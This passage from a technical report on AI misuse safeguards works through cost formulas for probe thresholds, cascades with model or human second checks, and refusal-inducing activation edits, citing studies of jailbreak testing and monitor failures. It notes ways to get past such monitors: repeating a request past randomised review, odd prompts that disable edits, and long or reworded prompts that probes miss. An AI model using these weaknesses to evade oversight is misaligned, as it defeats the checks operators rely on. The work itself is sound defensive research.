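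| Block at once | 1 − p |

The second check is better than allowing the request if the harm it catches, p × s × R, outweighs its cost and its false refusals, t + (1 − p) × f. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

p = (f + t) / (s × R + f).

It is better than blocking if the harmless requests it rescues, (1 − p) × (1 − f), outweigh its cost and its misses, t + p × (1 − s) × R. That gives the upper threshold:

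p = (1 − f − t) / ((1 − f) + (1 − s) × R).

With R = 1,000, s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and t = 0.01, the lower threshold is 0.06/900.05, or about 0.007%, and the upper one is 0.94/100.95, or about 0.93%. A single threshold would be about 0.1%, so the second check handles requests whose estimated probability of harm is between about one-fifteenth of that and nine times that.

Above the upper threshold, the second check is unnecessary because its result wouldn't change the decision. A text from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that many doctors would skip because it would leave a patient's probability of disease at 98% if the result were abnormal and 76% if it were normal. In the example above, an all-clear from the second check divides the odds of harm by about 9.5. A request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful drops to about 0.05%, and the safeguard should let it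 through. One with a 2% chance drops only to 0.2%, which is still above 0.1%, so the safeguard should block it whatever the second check finds.

### A cascade in the invented service

The three settings of the invented probe divide a day's million requests into four groups.

| Flagged at an FPR of | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm | Best action at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 33% | Block |
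| 0.1% but not 0.01% | 30 | about 900 | 3.2% | Block |
| 1% but not 0.1% | 15 | about 9,000 | 0.17% | Second check |
| None of these | 5 | about 990,000 | 0.0005% | Allow |

The next table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

| Policy | False refusals | Missed harms | Requests checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything flagged at 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Use both thresholds | 1,450 | 6.5 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
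| Check everything flagged at 1%, block nothing at once | 500 | 14.5 | 10,100 | 15,100 |

Using both thresholds nearly halves the cost. Checking every alarm doesn't reduce it, because the second check wrongly clears a tenth of the 80 harmful requests that the probe already identified well enough to block. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their cascade, which treated as harmless any request that the first stage didn't send to the second. When the first stage sent on few requests, the cascade could do worse than the first stage alone. They suggested letting the first stage classify requests as definitely harmless, definitely harmful or unsure.

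### Replacing the model with a human reviewer

A model can check a request for a few cents or less. A three-minute check by a person might cost $2, as much as 0.4 false refusals at $5 each. The table changes only t and keeps s and f the same.

| Cost of the second check (t) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 0.93% |
| 0.1 | 0.017% | 0.84% |
| 0.4 | 0.050% | 0.54% |
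| 0.8 | 0.094% | 0.15% |

As the cost of the second check, t, rises, the two thresholds move towards the single threshold of 0.1%. They meet when t is (s − f) × R/(R + 1), or about 0.85. Above that, the second check isn't worth using on any request.

A person may also be more accurate than the model. If a reviewer catches 98% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, the thresholds at t = 0.4 are 0.042% and 2.8%. The upper threshold is higher than for the model because this reviewer's all-clear is stronger evidence that a request is harmless. A developer with both options should use the model for requests with a chance of harm between 0.007% and about 0.44%, and the reviewer for requests from about 0.44% to 2.8%.

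### When both checks make the same mistakes

These formulas assume that the second check's error rates don't depend on the probe's score. If the second check tends to misclassify the same harmless requests as the probe, f is higher among the requests sent to it. Harmful requests in the doubtful range may also be harder than average to recognise, which lowers s. In the invented service, changing s to 0.7 and f to 0.2 for the doubtful requests raises the daily cost from 8,000 to about 12,400, which removes most of the cascade's advantage.

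If the two stages make independent errors, an alarm from each multiplies the odds of harm by that stage's TPR divided by its FPR. As the second stage repeats more of the first stage's errors, its multiplier falls toward 1. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the multiplier is 1 and the cascade is no better than its first stage, and warns that two prompts to the same model can come close to this.

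Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks are wrong together. If their error rates are a and b and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint error rate is

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

In a test of 15 open models judging whether claims were true or false, the correlation ρ among false claims averaged 0.25 between two models' written answers and 0.28 between probes on two models. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim, because accuracy varied so much from pair to pair.

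Even a correlation of 0.28 could make the second check wrongly stop most of the harmless requests it receives. Suppose the probe flags 1% of harmless requests and the second check would flag 5% if it were run on all of them. With independent errors, the second check wrongly stops 5% of the harmless requests that the probe sends it. With ρ = 0.28, it wrongly stops 66%. The correlation may be quite different for harmful and harmless requests than for true and false claims, so a developer should measure s and f on requests that its own probe flags as doubtful.

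Other studies of AI checkers found even more overlap in errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two AI agents that triage cases. Each was wrong about 19% to 20% of the time, and both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, 3.5 times as often as if their errors were independent (the correlation was 0.61). Sending only disagreements to people would therefore miss many of the system's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the errors that a cheap judge shared with its more expensive fallback were most concentrated among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts. A cascade accepts those verdicts without consulting the fallback, which often wouldn't have corrected the errors anyway.

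The evidence is more encouraging for a probe paired with a classifier that reads text. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts, the probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging their probe's scores with a language model's could improve on the probe alone, even when the language model performed worse than the probe. Neither result gives the value of f among doubtful harmless requests, which the cost formula needs.

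The second check can also be less accurate than the first. Alfano and colleagues set their probe and a general-purpose model, Kimi K3, to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation data. In long agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. With s = 0.727 and the other numbers unchanged, the upper threshold falls from 0.93% to 0.34%. On ordinary coding sessions, however, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions, while the three language models tested each flagged at most 0.09%, so a language model could still help clear the probe's false alarms.

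### Anthropic's production cascade

The cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran in shadow mode alongside the live service, sending about 5.5% of traffic to a second check and marking 0.05% for refusal. It used about 40 times less computation than a single classifier reading every exchange, and about eight times less than an earlier cascade of two text classifiers.

Most of the eightfold reduction in compute came from replacing the first stage. In the earlier cascade, a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage ran on all traffic and passed about 10% to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% brings the total to about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

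Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the earlier cascade and 0.019 for the previous generation of classifiers. One discovery is very little evidence, and the true rate could be as high as 0.028. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. The bounty program also found no attack on the earlier cascade that matched an unguarded model, but experts working outside the program did.

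For the earlier cascade, the team set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. The cost formula also gives a low threshold when the second check is cheap. The paper gives no rule for the probe's threshold, but its results can be roughly compared with the formula's. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, and only 0.05% of all traffic ended in refusal, so f was at most about 0.9%. If s is 0.9, R is 1,000 and a check costs a fifth of a cent, making t 0.0004, the lower threshold is about 0.001%. At that threshold, the bell-curve probe that catches 82% of harmful requests at an FPR of 0.1% would send on about 7.6% of traffic if one request in 10,000 were harmful, and 2.2% if one in 100,000 were. Anthropic's 5.5% falls between these figures.

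The system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, with both expressed as log odds, and has no upper threshold for blocking a request immediately. If it refused requests with a combined score above zero, a probe score of 6 would lead to refusal unless the classifier's score was below about −7.3. A high probe score therefore still counts when the classifier disagrees, which avoids much of the loss from the invented service's policy of checking everything. But the classifier also has to read requests whose outcome it is very unlikely to change.

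### Other ways of choosing doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for their Gemini cyber-misuse probe and sent requests that scored between them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone while sending about 8% of requests to Flash, although an appendix puts the share at about 3%. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the options, and the team picked the best cascade using test data. The saving in computation is clearer, since a cascade could match Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

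The method starts by sending every request to Flash, then moves requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing those that add the least weighted error per call saved. The point with the lowest error corresponds to the cost formula with t = 0. Sending more requests to Flash than at this point makes the results worse even if the calls are free. Saving more calls has the same effect as raising t. The method also uses validation data to find where Flash makes mistakes, so s and f don't have to be constant.

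McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model a fixed share of conversations, those with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and language model's scores. For all but the strongest language model, the combination beat either method alone. One fine-tuned model did as well when given only the 40% of conversations closest to the median as when given all of them.

Choosing cases near the median makes sense on the researchers' test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes. If both errors are equally bad, the single threshold is 50%, which should be close to the median score. In the invented service, however, the median request is almost certainly harmless, and the requests that need a second check rank between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection method for a deployed system.

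*SilentCall* (2026) tested a cascade that looks for malicious actions by AI agents. Its first stage is a fast classifier that rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical. On its own, the classifier caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Sending only critical calls to a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, cut the false positive rate to 1.73%. Sending warnings as well raised the rate to 4.45% and couldn't improve detection, because the classifier had already rated every malicious call as critical.

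An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cut false positives to 0.73% but missed two malicious calls, or 0.06%. The paper counts this as worse detection than having no second stage. But if one call in 10,000 is malicious, the smaller model is a better choice on cost than Qwen3.5-2B unless R is above about 167,000.

### The cost of waiting

A second check takes time, and during that time the safeguard must hold the answer back or let some of it reach the user. In *SilentCall*, the classifier alone took 4 milliseconds per call. Adding a language model raised the average to between 520 and 1,990 milliseconds when only critical calls went to it. The slowest option also had the lowest false positive rate, 0.67%, and missed nothing. Waiting for a probe's scores adds a smaller delay. With 64 simultaneous users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe Alfano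 and colleagues tested shared a processor with the model.

A developer can include the user's wait in t. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-second wait costs less than two cents, or about 0.003 false refusals. If users must wait an hour for a human reviewer, many will give up, and for them the delay is as bad as a refusal. That could easily push t above 0.85, where the second check stops being worthwhile. Human review before an answer therefore suits slow, high-value work better than ordinary chat. For chat, people can review requests afterwards and decide whether to restrict an account, but the user will already have received the help.

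### More alarms than people can read

In the invented service at R = 1,000, about 9,000 requests a day fall between the two thresholds. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 450 hours, a full working day for about 56 people. Suppose the team can read only 200 a day.

The safeguard should block the 150 highest-scoring requests, those flagged at an FPR of 0.01%, without sending them to review. Fifty of them are harmful. Reviewers with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would clear 95 of the 100 harmless requests but also release five harmful ones. At R = 1,000, those five count as much as 5,000 false refusals, so the net loss from review would equal about 4,900 false refusals.

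A review helps most when the chance of harm is close to the single threshold, because acting on the probe alone is most likely to be a serious mistake there. Such a review is worth about s − f, or 0.85 false refusals, before subtracting the reviewer's time. The developer should therefore raise t in both formulas until the number of requests between the thresholds matches what the team can read. The higher t accounts for the value of the other reviews the team has to give up.

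Which requests to review depends on R. At R = 1,000, the 200 reviews should go to requests flagged at 1% but not at 0.1%, where each review saves about 0.78 false refusals. At R = 100, they should go to requests flagged at 0.1% but not at 0.01%, where each saves about 0.6. The saving per review can also be used to decide whether to hire more reviewers. If a false refusal costs $5, a review that saves 0.78 of one is worth $3.90, so paying $2 for that review is worthwhile.

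The safeguard also needs a rule for requests that nobody reads. Leaving them in a queue after the model has answered amounts to allowing them. The best rule is to use the single threshold. At R = 1,000, the 8,800 unread requests have a 0.17% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so the safeguard should block them. Blocking them causes 8,800 false refusals, while allowing them would be as bad as about 14,700. At R = 100, the threshold is 1%, so the safeguard should allow them.

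Attackers can also exploit a randomised policy by repeating a request until it gets through, as Kramár and colleagues point out. If the safeguard reviews 200 of 9,000 doubtful requests at random and allows the rest, a harmful request among them would have about a 98% chance of escaping review on the first attempt.

A model check between the probe and the reviewers can reduce the queue, but perhaps not by enough. At the rates in Anthropic's shadow test, a service with a million requests a day would send 55,000 to the second-stage classifier and refuse 500. A team that can review 200 a day still couldn't check every refusal before it took effect. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, about 6.8% of test cases went to mandatory review, which would be 68,000 a day for this service. A developer with so few reviewers has to let the automated checks make most decisions, and should still reserve some of the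 200 reviews for the random audit of allowed traffic.

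## Choosing when and how strongly to edit activations

Blocking an answer prevents all the harm it could do, but it also leaves a harmless user without an answer. An activation edit usually prevents less harm, since the model may refuse only some harmful requests or answer them less usefully. It also usually affects harmless users less, since they may still get an answer that is only a little worse than usual. The developer also has to choose how strong the edit should be.

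### The threshold for an edit

Let e be the share of the harm that the edit prevents, and k the average damage it does to a harmless request, measured in false refusals. As with the fallback to a weaker model, the cost ratio for the edit is then e × R / k, so editing a request with probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when

p > k / (k + e × R).

A block has e = 1 and k = 1, which gives the familiar 1/(1 + R).

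Suppose an edit prevents 60% of the harm, burdens a harmless user a tenth as much as a false refusal would, and R is 1,000. The threshold for editing is then 0.1/600.1, or about 0.017%, compared with 0.1% for blocking.

Even with such a low threshold, leaving the edit on all the time would raise the invented service's total daily loss from 100,000 false refusals with no safeguard to about 140,000. A random request has only a 0.01% chance of being harmful, so editing every request would prevent an average loss of 0.0001 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 0.06 per request but add 0.10. An always-on edit is worthwhile only if k is below about π × e × R, which is 0.06 here.

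As with a fallback that prevents only part of the harm, a block is better at high probabilities. It takes over when

p > (1 − k) / ((1 − k) + (1 − e) × R),

or about 0.22% in this example. The requests that the invented probe flags at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1% have a 0.17% chance of being harmful, so the safeguard should edit those and block the more suspicious ones. The daily cost is then about 12,900, compared with 15,000 for blocking everything flagged at 1%. The second check in the previous section brought the cost down to 8,000, but it needs another model and makes users wait.

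### Kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a refusal vector. Lee and colleagues searched by hand for its multiplier α and the layers to edit. A multiplier does not always give gradual control. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes an edit that scales part of the model's attention calculation. Even a small change to the scaling factor produced nearly the full effect, so the factor worked like an on/off switch. Changing the number of edited layers gave much finer control.

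Another kind of edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. The software sets ("clamps") one feature to a fixed value, which determines the strength of the edit, then converts the list back into activations and lets the model continue. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) searched for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by checking which features were active while it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each of 52 candidates in turn and kept the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

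Activation capping limits activations to a range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction v that points from other characters a model can play towards its usual assistant persona. The edit is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies along v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5, an activation at 7 stays unchanged and one at 3 moves up to 5. The size of the push therefore depends on how far the model has drifted, and an activation that has not drifted gets no push at all.

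Lee and colleagues chose the threshold, layer and direction of comparison for their conditional edit by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the highest F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In the invented service, that rule implies that e × R / k, rather than R itself, is at least 9,999. If e is 0.6 and k is 0.1, R is at least about 1,700.

Some newer edits vary their strength by prompt. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the edit weakens when the activation already points in the desired direction. It also weakens on unfamiliar prompts and switches off if a prompt looks stranger than every prompt in a reference set. That protects harmless users with unusual requests, but an attacker might turn off a safety edit by writing a strange enough prompt.

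### Clamping a refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues measured refusals on Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless ones written to look suspicious. They measured lost ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
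| No edit | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamp at 12, only on prompts classified as unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

The edited model scored lower because it answered more questions incorrectly; the researchers found no refusals on MMLU or GSM8K. On MMLU, it picked option C far too often. Amplifying a feature for philosophy did at least as much damage. With that feature clamped, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from clamping features in general, not from making the model more cautious.

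The researchers recommended a clamp of 10 for balanced use and 12 where safety takes precedence. They judged the balance by eye, without stating how bad each kind of error is, and the recommendation of 12 is hard to defend. At 12, the edit stops 90% of the harmful prompts that the unedited model would have answered. If a newly wrong MMLU answer is as bad as a false refusal, k is 0.95, the sum of 0.62 for extra refusals and 0.33 for lost accuracy. Harmless users are then almost as badly off as if the service had blocked them, and the model still answers a tenth of those harmful prompts. Under the same assumption, whenever R is high enough to make 12 better than 10, a block is better than either.

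The share of harm prevented, e, also depends on the attack. Clamping two refusal features at 4 cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds computer-optimised text to a prompt, from 53.8% to 13.0%, and lowered the MMLU score by only three points. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping one of those features at 4 cut the success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. The edits therefore prevented about 76% of the harm in the first test and 5% in the second, though the comparison is rough because the first edit used two features and the second used one. A developer should estimate e from the attacks it expects, including those that rewrite the request.

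### Sparing harmless requests

The last row of the table shows how much a condition can help. With the condition, the edit still stopped 66% of the harmful prompts that would have got through, and it raised false refusals by only three percentage points. But the condition was a 7-billion-parameter text classifier from Wild Guard's creators, so it may do worse on other prompts.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed *AlphaSteer* to work without a separate condition for when to edit. It adds λΔh to the activation h, where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix learned from examples. Training confines Δ to directions along which harmless activations are close to zero, so Δh is close to zero for a harmless prompt. For a harmful prompt, Δh is close to the refusal vector. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, tested on seven kinds of jailbreak and on harmless XSTest prompts that resemble dangerous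 ones.

| Edit | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Lee and colleagues' conditional edit | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

Sheng and colleagues attribute the zero to a condition that misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. Lee and colleagues had seen few false refusals because they tested on general instructions from the same collection they used to build the condition. Researchers testing a rival method have little reason to tune it well, and choosing the threshold on data that included some maths problems might have prevented the failure. Even so, a value of k measured on one kind of harmless request may be badly wrong for another.

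AlphaSteer may do little enough harm to leave on for every request. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the share of jailbreaks stopped from 24.7% to 98.2%, so e is about 0.98, and lowered the average score on four tests of usefulness by 1.4 points. If k is 0.014 and R is 1,000, running it on every request in the invented service would prevent a loss of 0.098 per request and add a loss of 0.014. At R = 100, it would prevent a loss of only 0.0098, which is less than it adds, so it would not be worthwhile. A few hundred prompts can't reliably distinguish a k of 0.014 from one of 0.005, so a developer with a low R would need a much larger test. In the published experiments, jailbreak defence improved with strength while usefulness held steady. The experiments didn't use explicit costs or establish whether the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

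*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images. In its tests on MiniGPT-4, attacks succeeded less often as the edit strength rose, and usefulness stayed stable at every setting. The paper nevertheless calls an intermediate strength of about 5 the best balance. Stopping there would make sense only if stronger edits had some drawback or the benefit had levelled off.

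The tests of activation capping used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of typical values, over several ranges of layers. The best settings for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B both used the 25th percentile and cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

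Those settings came from a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both safety and ability. A frontier rules out bad settings, but choosing among the rest requires a cost ratio unless one of them has no downside. With e at 0.6 and k at zero, this edit should run on all traffic. The true k is probably higher, because the researchers chose the settings using the same tests they reported. Those tests also leave out novelists and game players who want the model to stay in character, the harmless users this edit seems most likely to affect.

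### Choosing strength and threshold together

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of strength "largely heuristic" and suggests a two-step search. The developer first finds the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, for example by repeating a few words whatever the prompt, and then searches weaker settings. A stronger edit may not prevent more harm. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), which edits how a model handles conflicting facts, the effect peaked and then fell as strength increased. The researchers sometimes used a weaker setting than the most effective one because it did better in checks for side effects.

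To measure e and k, a developer can run the same prompts with and without the edit at each strength and compare the answers. The prompts should be ones the monitor would flag, since those are the requests the edit will change. The run without the edit should use the original model, with no sparse autoencoder inserted, because the autoencoder can affect results even when nothing is clamped. In Phi-3 Mini, passing activations through it without clamping changed the GSM8K score from 82.5% to 85.7%.

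Net benefit then becomes

e × π × TPR − k × (1 − π) × FPR / R.

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B at seven strengths, enough data to try this. In the next table, each extra refusal of a harmless Wild Guard prompt and each newly wrong MMLU answer counts as one false refusal. The last three columns give net benefit per million requests in the invented service at R = 100.

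| Clamp | e | k | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 20.7 | 32.3 | 29.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 24.9 | 38.4 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 8.5 |
| Block instead | 1 | 1 | 49 | 70 | −5 |

The best strength depends on the threshold. A team that had already fixed the FPR at 1% would choose a clamp of 2.5 and get a net benefit of 30.0. Searching the whole grid of thresholds and strengths raises the net benefit to 44.1, with a stronger edit on fewer requests. But blocking at an FPR of 0.1% gives 70, so this edit is a poor replacement for a block. It is more useful for requests that shouldn't be blocked because they are too likely to be innocent.

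The result also depends on what people use the service for. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 lowered accuracy on MMLU from 59% to 53%, but on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 7%. For a service used mainly for maths homework, k at a clamp of 3 would be about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

#### Different strengths for different requests

Doctors often give a higher dose to patients at higher risk, because the extra benefit is then more likely to justify the extra side effects. A safeguard can likewise use a stronger edit on more suspicious requests. Each step up in strength prevents some extra harm, Δe, and does some extra damage, Δk, so it is worthwhile when

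p > Δk / (Δk + Δe × R).

Applying this to all seven strengths of the Llama edit, with R = 100 and a block as the final step, gives the following policy.

| Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12% | Leave the request alone |
| 0.12% to 0.22% | Clamp at 0.5 |
| 0.22% to 0.41% | Clamp at 1.5 |
| 0.41% to 0.89% | Clamp at 2 |
| 0.89% to 1.6% | Clamp at 2.5 |
| Above 1.6% | Block |

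Clamps of 3 and 4 are never the best choice, because blocking is already better at any probability of harm high enough for them to beat a clamp of 2.5. This policy needs calibrated probabilities, and it gains very little in the invented service. It would edit only requests with a 0.17% chance of harm, and clamping those at 0.5 adds the equivalent of about 0.4 catches a day to the 70 from blocking at an FPR of 0.1%. A developer should check that the gain is larger than this before building a system with several clamp strengths.

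Comparing two monitors for such a system requires a measure that covers several thresholds at once. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, developed one for doctors, who may use a single estimate of heart risk to decide on lifestyle advice, check-ups and statins. Simply adding the net benefits of two treatments is wrong when one does more good than the other. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, then

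total net benefit = net benefit of statins + ½ × net benefit of the programme.

For an edit with several strengths, Δe replaces the half. The developer calculates each monitor's ordinary net benefit at each step's threshold, multiplies it by that step's Δe and adds the results. The monitor with the higher total is better for that policy.

When treatments form a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral,

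∫ ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt,

where TP(t) and FP(t) are the true and false positives per person at threshold t, and ω(t) is the weight of that threshold. The weight is small if either correct treatment does little good or unnecessary treatment does little harm, since errors at that threshold then matter less. In an example using data from the Framingham Heart Study, the researchers chose the weights for lifestyle advice and monitoring after talking to a clinician. A model with many predictors scored 8.2 per 100 people and a simpler one 7.7. They recommend reporting the measure alongside the decision curve, because one total can hide the fact that different models are better at different thresholds.

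### The case against edits

The strongest reason to avoid edits is that they can change behaviour nobody thought to test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) added vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness to six models. Depending on the trait, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Pushing one Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%. Earlier work described in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, for some concepts, adding the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

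*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five editing methods on three small models and checked for side effects. Removing refusal lowered scores on common-sense morality by up to 26%. Edits meant to reduce hallucination shifted political answers 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The researchers had first discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, then chosen the layer and strength with the best validation score. Like a fixed FPR limit, this filter does not account for how harmful the changes are, and it may miss changes in moral or political answers because it checks only ordinary instructions. The study did not test edits that add refusal, because earlier work had found that they make models refuse everything. Its figures therefore apply only indirectly to a safety edit.

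Edits are also hard to audit because an edited answer may look like an unedited one. This difficulty was part of the objection to Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5.

Defenders of edits can reply that at least some side effects have a known cause. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues tested, a vector's alignment with the model's refusal direction predicted more than 85% of the variation in its effect on one type of jailbreak. Removing the part of the vector that overlapped with that direction reduced the effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that vectors with their safety-damaging part removed had, on average, 105% of their original intended effect in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama 8B and 88% in Qwen 14B. These fixes suit edits meant to change something like tone. They would not help edits meant to cause refusals, because the main side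 effects of those edits are false refusals and lost accuracy. AlphaSteer's approach is more promising for edits of that kind.

The audit problem is easier to solve if the developer is willing. The software can log every edit and tell the user about it. The developer can also rerun a random sample of edited requests without the edit and have reviewers compare the two answers. If 10% of harmless users are getting worse answers, a sample of 1,000 harmless requests would measure that share to within about two percentage points.

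## Keeping a threshold valid after launch

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes it. The table shows how four kinds of change affect the error rates and how a developer would notice each.

| What changes | Effect on the error rates | How a developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of harmless requests | The FPR rises or falls | The number of alarms changes, and so does the share that reviewers find to be false |
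| The prevalence of harm | Both rates stay the same, but the best threshold moves | Random audits find more or less harm |
| The model whose activations the probe reads | Both rates can move, in either direction | Stored test prompts get different scores |
| Attackers' behaviour | The TPR usually falls | The number of alarms hardly changes, so the signs come from audits, new tests or reports of harm |

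The number of alarms is easy to monitor, but it mostly reflects the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the invented service with a million requests a day raises about 1,080 alarms, 80 of them genuine. The daily total varies by about 33 in either direction by chance. The developer would notice the same day if the FPR doubled, because the total would rise to 2,080. But if attackers found ways to halve the TPR, the total would fall by only 40, which is also the effect of a 4% fall in the FPR.

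Different problems can also produce the same number of alarms. The total would rise to about 1,800 if harmful requests became ten times as common, or if the FPR rose to 0.17%. With R = 100, the best threshold would be lower after the first change and probably higher after the second. Reviewing 100 alarms would usually show which change had happened, because about 44 would be genuine in the first case and about 4 in the second.

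### Requests unlike the test data

Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on very long ones. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. Another probe, which added up 20 separate maximum scores, caught every attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short prompts. A developer would notice so many false alarms within minutes. The averaging probe's misses would be almost impossible to notice, because it also raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones.

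Training on long prompts can help. It cut one probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, at a false positive rate of 1.2%, but training required 22 times the resources.

Requests can also differ from the test data in style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. However, they caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other collections of harmful prompts, and they flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in a third collection.

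The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the phrasing of the training prompts. To check, they made harmless copies of harmful prompts, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these copies, and rewording the copies removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

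These probes had an unusually easy training task, since phrasing alone could separate most of the examples. The study also reported accuracy at only one threshold, so it doesn't show how much a new one would have helped. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the AUROC of safety probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with that AUROC usually ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones, and no threshold would make it useful.

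A developer can look for such problems before launch. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, proposes holding out each of 18 datasets in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. The same method works with products, languages or months of traffic. It gives a better estimate than a random split of the same data of how far the error rates might move, and it might reveal a mismatch like the one that nearly doubled Gao's false alarms on AgentDojo.

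### When the model changes

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so updating the model can make the probe unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them, without retraining them, after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained the information, but the directions the old probes measured were slightly off.

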